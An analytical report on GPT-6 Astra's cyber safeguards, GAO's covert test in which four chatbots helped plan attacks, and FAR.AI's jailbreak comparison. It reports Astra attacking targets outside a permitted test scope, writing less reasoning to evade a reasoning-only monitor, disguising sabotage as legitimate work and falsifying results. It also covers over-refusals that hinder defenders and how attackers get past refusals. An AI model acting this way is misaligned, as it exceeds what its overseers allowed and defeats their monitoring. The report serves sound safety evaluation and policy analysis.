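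OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reported on 19 August that this work was still on hold, along with the company's largest planned training run. The run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards were sufficient for release.

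OpenAI did not give all later models the same rating as Astra. On 22 September, it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High and gave the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6. Astra wrote working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in a browser engine in up to 31.5% of attempts, compared with 5.5% for Sol and none for Luna. The system card, last revised on 29 September, does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's rating and the test results below apply only to the original model.

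### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects some of the answers were in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different one from memory. This is why OpenAI also built the test with recent flaws.

The best evidence comes from longer tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra without giving it ideas. Astra found new flaws in a widely used browser and broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the browser version they were testing lacked some of its normal defences, and Astra took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also turned an ordinary user account into full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

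Irregular, the outside firm behind the content-based refusal framework, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

One browser and one operating system are weak public evidence for "many" hardened systems. The condition about carrying out a whole attack has stronger outside support, because Astra took over the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network in every run that finished. Rating the model Critical seems right as a precaution, even if the evidence isn't conclusive.

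### Refusal training

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse prohibited cyber requests and to resist jailbreaks. The figures in this table come from OpenAI and measure the model without its classifiers.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Safety score on chats from real use | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Safety score on synthetic agent tasks | 0.998 | 0.992 |
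| Safety score on agent tasks modelled on real use | 0.985 | 0.997 |

The improvement on jailbreaks is probably smaller than it looks. Other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. Astra's score of 91.5% is more informative than the gap between the two models, because half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. On chats from real use, Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, though the difference may be noise.

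A refusal rate of 91.5% would not by itself stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, but the later layers of safeguards clearly matter.

OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter version of the refusal rules, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. Under these rules, Astra refuses most dual-use requests that it would normally answer. This is a useful option between ordinary service and a ban, although an honest penetration tester whose account is wrongly considered high-risk would lose much of the model's value.

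### Classifiers

The classifiers work in two stages, like those in Anthropic's newer design. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a specially trained reasoning model assigns the answer to a threat category, if one applies, and blocks high-risk answers.

For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds detectors that monitor Astra's internal state while it generates text. If a detector signals that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the output until another check has finished. A user with a harmless request sees a short delay, whereas a single-stage system might have refused it.

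The classifiers are designed to block more than the model is trained to refuse. They stop users outside the vetted programme from doing large-scale automated vulnerability research or linking several exploits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the public version as limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review, with exploit creation blocked.

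OpenAI tested the classifiers on difficult examples from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic conversations. It says the reasoning model performed about as well as GPT-5.5's, so most of Astra's added protection seems to come from other safeguards, such as the refusal training. Difficult examples are a sensible test of whether the system recognises misuse, but they don't measure how many of its flags would be false in ordinary use.

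### Monitoring what the model thinks and does

A separate monitor checks whether Astra exceeds its instructions, for example by deleting data the user didn't ask it to delete. The monitor reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can review what happened and let the work resume.

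This could protect a utility from its own AI agent. It helps less against an attacker who tells an agent to break into a network, because the agent is then doing what its user wants. The misuse classifiers have to catch that case.

The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step beforehand, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Its protection also depends on how the customer connects. OpenAI does not use it on the Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, some requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests or pause the work.

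Reading the chain of thought has also become less reliable. When OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. AISI's own test showed a similar change, from 48% to 93%. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could leave out incriminating thoughts. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning.

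A monitor can usually detect hacking from a model's actions. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading only its reasoning. Astra then wrote less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every attack. This is reassuring about obvious break-ins, but in a different test Astra disguised some sabotage as part of legitimate work.

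### Enforcement against accounts

Accounts that trigger enough warnings go to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply the stricter refusal rules, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Repeated attempts to link exploits together can count against a user even if each request was allowed on its own.

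Businesses that build products on Astra can attach a user identifier to each request. If one of their users misuses the model, OpenAI can act against that person without cutting off the whole business. This partly solves the problem of shared accounts. It doesn't help when a thief uses a business's stolen key directly, as the French-speaking hacktivist did with Claude, because the thief can choose the identifier or leave it out.

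OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk across whole operations and campaigns. It has given its monitors access to more context for users it considers high-risk. It has not published a detection rate for attacks split across sessions or accounts, the figure that would matter most for a case like GTG-1002.

### What outsiders tested

Six groups of outsiders tested Astra before release, but only one group tried to jailbreak its cyber safeguards.

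| Tester | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Four unnamed red-teaming companies | Jailbreaks | None that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Irregular | Hacking ability | 86 of 226 challenges solved |
| Gray Swan | Hijacking of AI agents | Estimated success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5% |
| SecureBio | Biological ability and safeguards | 82.9% of harmful requests refused; 95.3% of benign ones allowed |
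| UK AISI | Unauthorised actions; written reasoning | Attacks outside the permitted scope in some simulations |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | 17 falsifications in 10,000 baseline runs |

The four red-teaming companies had more access than an ordinary customer. OpenAI told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, so they could look for weak points systematically. They had also worked on earlier OpenAI models. The system card doesn't give their names or the length of the testing, which makes it hard to judge how much their failure to find a jailbreak means.

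OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked prohibited help and left the model able to do useful work. For cybersecurity, it measured that remaining ability with ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a good test of whether a jailbroken model can still write difficult browser exploits, but a poor test of whether it would help an intruder find default passwords and send commands to a pump controller. Booz Allen's factory test suggests that this simpler help can be enough to move machinery.

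OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company says it has added mitigations and is still testing them. Its testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of their automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The outside companies may have found nothing because they had less information and fewer resources, so their result doesn't prove that no jailbreaks remain.

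Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. This matters to defenders because an agent examining an intruder's files may find instructions planted there. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's but still too high for an agent that can control equipment without human approval.

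SecureBio's figures, which are for biology, are the only outside ones that measure both how often the model refuses requests it should refuse and how often it allows benign ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Astra refused more of the former but allowed fewer of the latter. A similar outside test for cybersecurity, with questions from utility engineers among the benign requests, would be more useful here than another count of jailbreaks.

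AISI simulated hard hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It did not test the misuse safeguards. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often identified the environment as possibly simulated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Even so, a utility that hires someone to test its systems with Astra should write the limits of the test into the instructions.

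At least two of these testers had little time. Apollo had three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. It concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested. AISI said limited time had restricted the depth of its work on monitoring.

### Daybreak and what it unlocks

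Daybreak access, also called Trusted Access for Cyber, is open to individuals and organisations that do authorised defensive work. Individuals verify their identity and request access, while organisations apply for their teams. OpenAI is admitting users in phases, and it restricts access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. To use Daybreak Blue, the version with fewer refusals, individual members must also turn on extra account security, or they get the ordinary model.

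The system card is less clear about how OpenAI checks an applicant's purpose. It mentions verification and accountability, but not what evidence a tester must provide or whether the target's owner must confirm the work. Anthropic is more specific about the evidence it wants from applicants to its programme.

Approval greatly increases the share of security tasks that Astra completes. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For red-team tasks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%, and for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities it reached 100%.

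These figures also show that the safeguards limit what defenders without approval can do. An engineer who needs to know whether a flaw in her control software is exploitable will usually get no working demonstration from the public version. OpenAI acknowledged before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Over-refusals in the student defence competition suggest that they will hinder some routine work too.

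Under Daybreak Blue, monitoring continues and the highest-risk help remains forbidden. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. This suggests that OpenAI still meaningfully limits what users in the programme can do, but it doesn't show whether Astra would help with an authorised test of a power station.

### Who uses it

Most of the users OpenAI names are public agencies, including NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry has the clearest link to essential services, because it uses Daybreak to find and fix flaws in software for civilian infrastructure.

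CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Such fixes also benefit small organisations that would never apply to Daybreak.

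ENISA and the EU's own incident response team reviewed 27 software projects using models from several developers. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws found and confirmed 95% as genuine. Most of Dragos's findings from Mythos Preview were wrong, but those were raw results. A public agency would normally filter its findings before sending them to maintainers.

OpenAI chose these examples, which include no named water company, grid operator or bank. National agencies are sensible early users because they can pass on what they learn, but their success doesn't show that the programme works for a utility with two IT staff.

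### Stolen accounts and misjudged applicants

Vetting can help defenders much more than attackers, even when some decisions are wrong. Suppose that 100,000 people each want one proof-of-concept exploit, that 100 of them are attackers, and that vetting approves 80% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers. The table combines these invented figures with the completion rates from OpenAI's tests.

| | Ordinary version only | Vetted access | Unlocked for everyone |
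|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who get an exploit | About 2 | About 7 | 92 |
| Defenders who get an exploit | About 2,400 | About 74,000 | About 92,000 |

Vetted access gives defenders about 31 times as many exploits as the ordinary version, and attackers about three times as many. This is worthwhile if a typical exploit does limited harm. It is harder to justify for an exploit that could shut down a city's water supply, because the harm from five more attackers might outweigh the benefit of a great deal of testing. This is a good reason to keep some help blocked even for approved users.

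Most of the remaining risk comes from the five attackers who were wrongly approved. Five stolen accounts would add about the same amount. Attackers may prefer stealing an account to filing a false application, because a stolen account comes with its owner's verified identity and good record. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model, and the extra account security should make theft harder. Laura Ellis of the security company Arctic Wolf writes in SC Media that valid credentials remain the cheapest way into a system. She was discussing company networks, but the same logic applies to Daybreak.

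Theft would be hard to notice from token use alone. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, while the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. A complete takeover of a hardened network could therefore account for about one four-thousandth of such a customer's monthly token use. The monitors would have to recognise what the model was doing, and an attack may look much like the authorised tests the account normally runs.

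Verifying identity therefore solves only part of the dual-use problem. It gives the developer someone to hold responsible and probably deters people from misusing the model under their own names, but it doesn't show that a network's owner has agreed to a test. For high-risk work on infrastructure, OpenAI could ask the owner to confirm the target and the dates, then limit the unlocked model to that test. Someone who stole a tester's account would then also have to compromise the utility's approval. The extra step would slow emergency work, so incident responders would need a faster route.

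## The US Government Accountability Office's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four chatbots without telling their developers, whereas the outside groups that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release worked on terms agreed with OpenAI. GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok and asked for help planning attacks. All four chatbots refused at first but eventually supplied information that the investigators could use in a plan.

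### How GAO ran the test

GAO conducted the tests reported in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios: a physical attack on the electrical grid, meant to cause economic harm, and an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties. GAO randomly assigned two of the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 to each scenario and tested each platform once.

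GAO identified the platforms only by letter in its report, and withheld its prompts and the techniques that got past the safeguards. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), the agency had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish anything. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

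Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours, though GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Both platforms in the grid scenario proposed specific sites. Only one of them suggested when to attack, and it gave just a season, whereas both platforms in the explosives scenario gave an exact date and time.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. Hassan's summary, that a terrorist could log on and leave with "a concrete playbook" within 12 hours, therefore goes a little too far. GAO's own wording, that the platforms produced feasible information that could assist an attacker, is easier to defend.

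### Checking the plans

GAO couldn't carry out the attacks, so it worked with experts to identify which parts of the plans it could check safely. Investigators then did research, visited the sites and interviewed specialists. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said experts had confirmed that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The commander of a bomb squad confirmed that the explosive device would detonate.

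Site visits showed that one map had roads in the wrong place and one plan did not account for high walls around the targets, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event.

Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had some errors and the explosives plans had none. But only the explosives plans gave exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. His description therefore seems to slightly overstate the models' accuracy.

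These mistakes would not necessarily have stopped an attacker, because anyone who visited the site would notice a wall or a misplaced road, as the investigators did. The errors matter more for someone who relies on the plan without visiting the site.

GAO called the plans "largely viable", a judgement about planning, much like Frenos's results on industrial attacks. GAO says success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied. It modified some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. Homeland Security News Wire describes a chatbot's safeguards as only the first of several defences, most of which it considers unfinished. If those safeguards fail, a substation still has its other defences, including walls, cameras, patrols and spare equipment.

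### Which safeguards acted

GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform. Refusals came first and slowed the investigators down. Walsh said that one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got redirections towards something safer. He thought the company was almost showing off its safeguards. These proportions fairly describe the model's usual behaviour, but an attacker can ignore 200 refusals and redirections if the remaining answers contain what he needs.

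There is less evidence that the companies acted against accounts. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, which would not have hindered an attacker who had already copied the answers. GAO could not determine whether the removals were a safeguard or a fault.

Late detection is less of a failure with a physical attack than with a cyberattack. Booz Allen's model needed only minutes to cross a factory network, but someone planning to attack a substation still has to prepare and travel. If a company noticed the conversations a day later and told the police, the police might still have time to stop the attack. Suspending the account alone would leave the attacker free to carry on.

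### Why safeguards let harmful requests through

GAO's success was consistent with its earlier publication, *Malicious use of generative AI*, which cited the finding of the US standards agency NIST and others that no AI system can be fully secured. The reasons are fairly general, and most also apply to the intrusions in Mexico and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

The most basic problem is that a model can't verify why someone is asking, so the attackers in both cases could claim to be honest testers. Walsh told FedScoop that the technology can't currently work out the motive behind a question. Developers can rely less on knowing the motive if they judge what an answer would enable and reserve the riskiest help for users they have vetted.

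A harmful project can also consist largely of requests that are harmless on their own. Engineers, journalists and students all ask how substations work, why some power cuts last longer than others, or what a particular area looks like on a map. Account monitoring can link these requests if the user makes them all from the same account.

Developers train refusals and classifiers on examples, so a request worded unlike those examples may get through even though a careful human reader would recognise its subject. The model still has to interpret a disguised request correctly to answer it, so a detector that monitors the model's internal state or checks the finished answer may still catch it.

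An attacker refused by one company's chatbot can try another's. If each of four services independently stopped nine attackers in ten (an invented figure), about a third of attackers who tried all four would get help from at least one. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing reports of misuse and by all meeting the same minimum standard.

### The companies' replies

All four companies said in written comments that their products had improved since the tests. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, though it said it could not verify GAO's findings. It added that it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail.

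Anthropic objected that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, had tested at only one point in time, and could not compare platforms that had faced different scenarios. GAO agreed with all three points. These limitations make the report an unsound basis for ranking the four chatbots.

The small number of tests weakens GAO's main finding much less, because one success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. Four successes in four tests also suggest that the safeguards' failures weren't rare accidents. If a tester with this much skill and time typically succeeded only half the time, the chance of four successes in four tests would be about one in 16.

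Anthropic also pointed out that GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches, so it had not measured uplift. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope.

That answer is unsatisfying, because GAO does say that the chatbots took hours to finish plans that could otherwise have taken weeks or months. The estimate is plausible but, like those of Dragos and PNNL, does not come from a timed comparison. GAO concedes that the details were not novel and that many are available online, but adds that the chatbots could raise ideas that basic research would not have readily turned up. If so, that might matter more than the speed, but GAO would need a second group of planners working without AI to show it.

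Google said GAO had tested earlier models. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson made the same point to ABC News and cited safety improvements in the GPT-6 family. The point is reasonable, since GAO finished testing months before it published, and a report on AI models will always be somewhat out of date. But ordinary customers were using these versions in spring 2026. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), Hassan said the older models are still out there.

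As a further explanation, SpaceXAI said that it moderates accounts according to their risk, and that GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. Payment and location are weak protection against an attacker inside the country, who can buy a subscription like anyone else, though they may be useful signals across millions of users.

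OpenAI took 325 of the responses it had reviewed and submitted the requests behind them to GPT-6 Astra, which has much stricter safeguards than the older model. Astra generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and said that Astra refused the prompts that had produced them.

OpenAI ran this comparison itself, and GAO did not verify it. The design also favors Astra. The investigators had written those prompts for an older model and changed their approach when it refused. Replaying the prompts shows that Astra resists them, but not that it would resist investigators who could adapt to its refusals. Giving the investigators another 12 hours with Astra would have been a much better test.

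OpenAI seems to have found breaches of its policies in only three of the 325 responses, yet GAO ended up with a usable plan. Those three may have contained most of the dangerous help. It would be more worrying if the permitted answers contributed a good deal, because then a model that followed OpenAI's policies perfectly would still have been useful to the attacker.

OpenAI made a related complaint that the report doesn't consistently separate what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. I think OpenAI has a point, since GAO acknowledges using outside sources. GAO could have given each company a confidential list showing where every element of the plan came from, without publishing anything dangerous.

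### What measuring uplift requires

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the sort of study that would answer Anthropic's objection. In it, some participants use a language model and the internet, while others use only the internet. Experts rate each person's work for accuracy and completeness, and the researchers compare the groups.

A controlled test of GAO's grid scenario would need enough participants, randomly assigned to work with or without a chatbot, all with the same objective and time limit. Grid engineers would then score the plans without knowing who had used a chatbot. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ in skill from those who don't.

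The comparison group is hard to arrange because search engines now return answers written by AI. A group with "only the internet" may therefore be using a language model too, which would make the measured uplift look smaller. One of Anthropic's earlier policies avoided this problem by using the web of about 2023 as the baseline, but nobody can give participants that version to search.

The hacking study by RAND, which mostly found no clear difference between people with and without AI, was of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the study, which had 157 participants, to examine lower-skilled attackers. Participants with AI tools almost never succeeded in the harder challenges. A task that nearly everyone fails provides little evidence about uplift, because a model may have helped people complete most of the task even if no one finished it.

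The study's size also limits the effects it could detect. If 10% of people completed an attack without AI (an invented figure), a study with about 78 people in each group would usually detect an increase to 27% with AI. It would detect an increase to 15% only about one time in six, though 50% more successful attackers would matter to a utility. RAND's result is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of 2025, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

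The RAND study also dated quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) followed it up in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, which compared AI agents with humans. They concluded that AI capabilities as of April 2026 had made offensive hacking available to far more people, including those without special expertise, than the language models of 2025 had. The follow-up addresses a slightly different question, because an agent that does the work itself can succeed where a person who only takes its advice would fail.

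Studies of weapons have had similarly mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A 2024 exercise with 15 red-team groups found no significant uplift. A later trial with 57 novices found that models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 made the novices' answers about four times as accurate. The tasks differed, so better models may account for only part of the change.

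RAND recommends that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. These reports would be useful, although trials with people are slow, and a developer may have replaced the model before the results are ready. RAND's researchers also want threat analysts and AI companies to build a widely accessible database that links AI misuse with malicious cyber activity. The database could show whether uplift in the laboratory corresponds to more attacks in practice.

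### FAR.AI's comparison of developers

GAO's results can't show which developer had the best safeguards, because GAO tested each platform only once, on a single scenario. The research group FAR.AI gave several models the same tests and published the comparison in August. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 randomly generated jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones on the leading models of four developers in July. The tests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one domain.

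| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The results differed greatly between companies that describe their safety work in similar terms. An attacker whose requests Claude or ChatGPT refused could have switched to Grok, where more than three-quarters of the expert-guided jailbreaks were universal.

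Protection also varied by domain. With expert guidance, the researchers had found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, but they found none on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI had apparently strengthened protection only for biological weapons.

These results help assess the companies' claims that newer models are safer. FAR.AI's findings are encouraging for Anthropic and OpenAI, and it found no universal jailbreaks in the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either. The case is weaker for Google and SpaceXAI, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 both failed readily in July despite having higher version numbers than the models GAO tested. Either company may have fixed the problems before replying to GAO.

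A clean result from FAR.AI would not guarantee that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could withstand GAO's investigators. Even with no failures in 1,000 random attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about three in 1,000. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, as a person does over 12 hours. GAO's investigators needed only enough answers for one plan, which a technique that works half the time can provide without being a universal jailbreak.

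FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires every leading model to resist a set of common jailbreaks, so that no known or easily discovered version of them can reliably get operational help with the five kinds of threat. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several of them already use. Among other measures, they recommend independent filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, so that the model is still protected if one layer fails.

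The standard is explicitly modest. A model may still be insecure if it meets the standard, but failing means it lacks protections that its competitors already use. This seems right for a first standard, because no developer could call its requirements impossible. FAR.AI plans to update it as attacks change. FAR.AI has also attacked Anthropic's classifiers as an outside tester, so it would be good for another group to repeat the comparison.

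### The gap in testing for physical attacks

The five domains in FAR.AI's tests include explosives but not physical attacks on infrastructure in general, so a plan to damage a substation without explosives or hacking would fall outside all of them. Timm and colleagues argue that if safeguards fail in the areas where developers have made the most effort, they are probably weak elsewhere too. That is reasonable, but strong safeguards in those areas don't imply strong safeguards elsewhere, because a model with excellent classifiers for biology and hacking may have nothing comparable for a physical attack on the grid.

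Developers' risk thresholds have the same gap. The usage policies all forbid such attacks in some form, but thresholds are what oblige a developer to measure a danger and add protection before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two thresholds based on uplift, one for helping a non-expert produce and deploy a CBRN weapon and the other for helping a moderately skilled person find and exploit new software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra likewise covers hacking. A model could become better at planning physical attacks on substations without crossing any of these thresholds.

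Government testing has concentrated on much the same subjects. teiss' *What we know about US stress tests* lists the priorities of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as cyberattacks on American infrastructure, chemical and biological weapons, and corruption of the data used to train American models. The list doesn't mention physical attacks on infrastructure. The White House has also been developing a voluntary arrangement for testing the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, officials told companies that the arrangement would not include open-weight models.

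GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) also found that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance for assessing risks to infrastructure did not require agencies to fully measure how likely AI-related attacks were or how much harm they could do. Without those estimates, it is hard to say how much testing should focus on physical attacks compared with hacking.

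There are sensible reasons for the present priorities. Biological weapons could kill far more people than an attack on a substation, and models have improved most visibly at hacking. People have also long been able to plan crude physical attacks without AI, so it may add little. But a long power cut can endanger people who depend on hospitals or water pumps, and nobody can know how much AI helps without measuring it. GAO's test appears to be the only published test of several leading chatbots' safeguards against use in planning a physical attack on the grid, and it consisted of two trials.

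A developer could close the gap with existing methods. It could have grid engineers write a confidential set of harmful requests, run them on the released product with every safeguard on, and have the engineers judge the answers. The test should include multi-step projects, since single questions would miss the problem that OpenAI's replay suggests. It should also include ordinary requests from planners, emergency managers and insurers, who have to think about how substations fail. A safeguard that blocked their requests could leave the grid less well protected.

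### What Congress plans

Hassan will chair the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. She has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. GAO made no recommendations in its report, because it examined private products rather than a government programme.

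She told NHPR that she wants a law requiring companies to show, before releasing a new model, that its safeguards prevent the kind of misuse GAO found. Companies would also have to tell law enforcement about people who try to manipulate their models in this way. Her committee would examine what defences infrastructure needs, possibly including defensive AI. Democrats hope to combine this with the work of other committees in a single AI package.

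The requirement to prove safeguards before release will depend heavily on what counts as proof. If no AI system can be fully secured, a law that demanded certainty would block every model. FAR.AI's standard could serve as a minimum, since a regulator can check it repeatedly with little effort. But it would have to cover physical attacks on infrastructure, because otherwise a model could meet the standard and still fail GAO's grid scenario. A regulator could also give skilled testers a fixed number of hours with the finished product and have grid engineers assess what they obtained. GAO's 12 hours would be a starting point, though probably too short for a final standard.

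Reporting to the police suits physical attacks fairly well, because some time usually passes between the plan and the attack. But as with classifiers, most reports would concern harmless people, such as students, researchers and the curious. Requiring a report only after a human reviewer has found signs of a real target or real preparations would be more useful, although it would miss attackers who reveal neither.

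The bill also needs to become law, which would require President Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority. Hassan says Trump would rather move fast on AI than regulate it. She argues that common rules would protect companies from competitive pressure to cut testing and release models sooner. FAR.AI's results give her argument some support, because careful developers currently take on the burden of strong safeguards while an attacker can use a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

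A rule for new releases would not cover the older models that Hassan complained about, unless Congress also required developers to update or withdraw them. It also could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Her committee's work on the defences of infrastructure therefore has value apart from the AI bill, because better walls and spare transformers would help against an attacker who used an old model or no chatbot.
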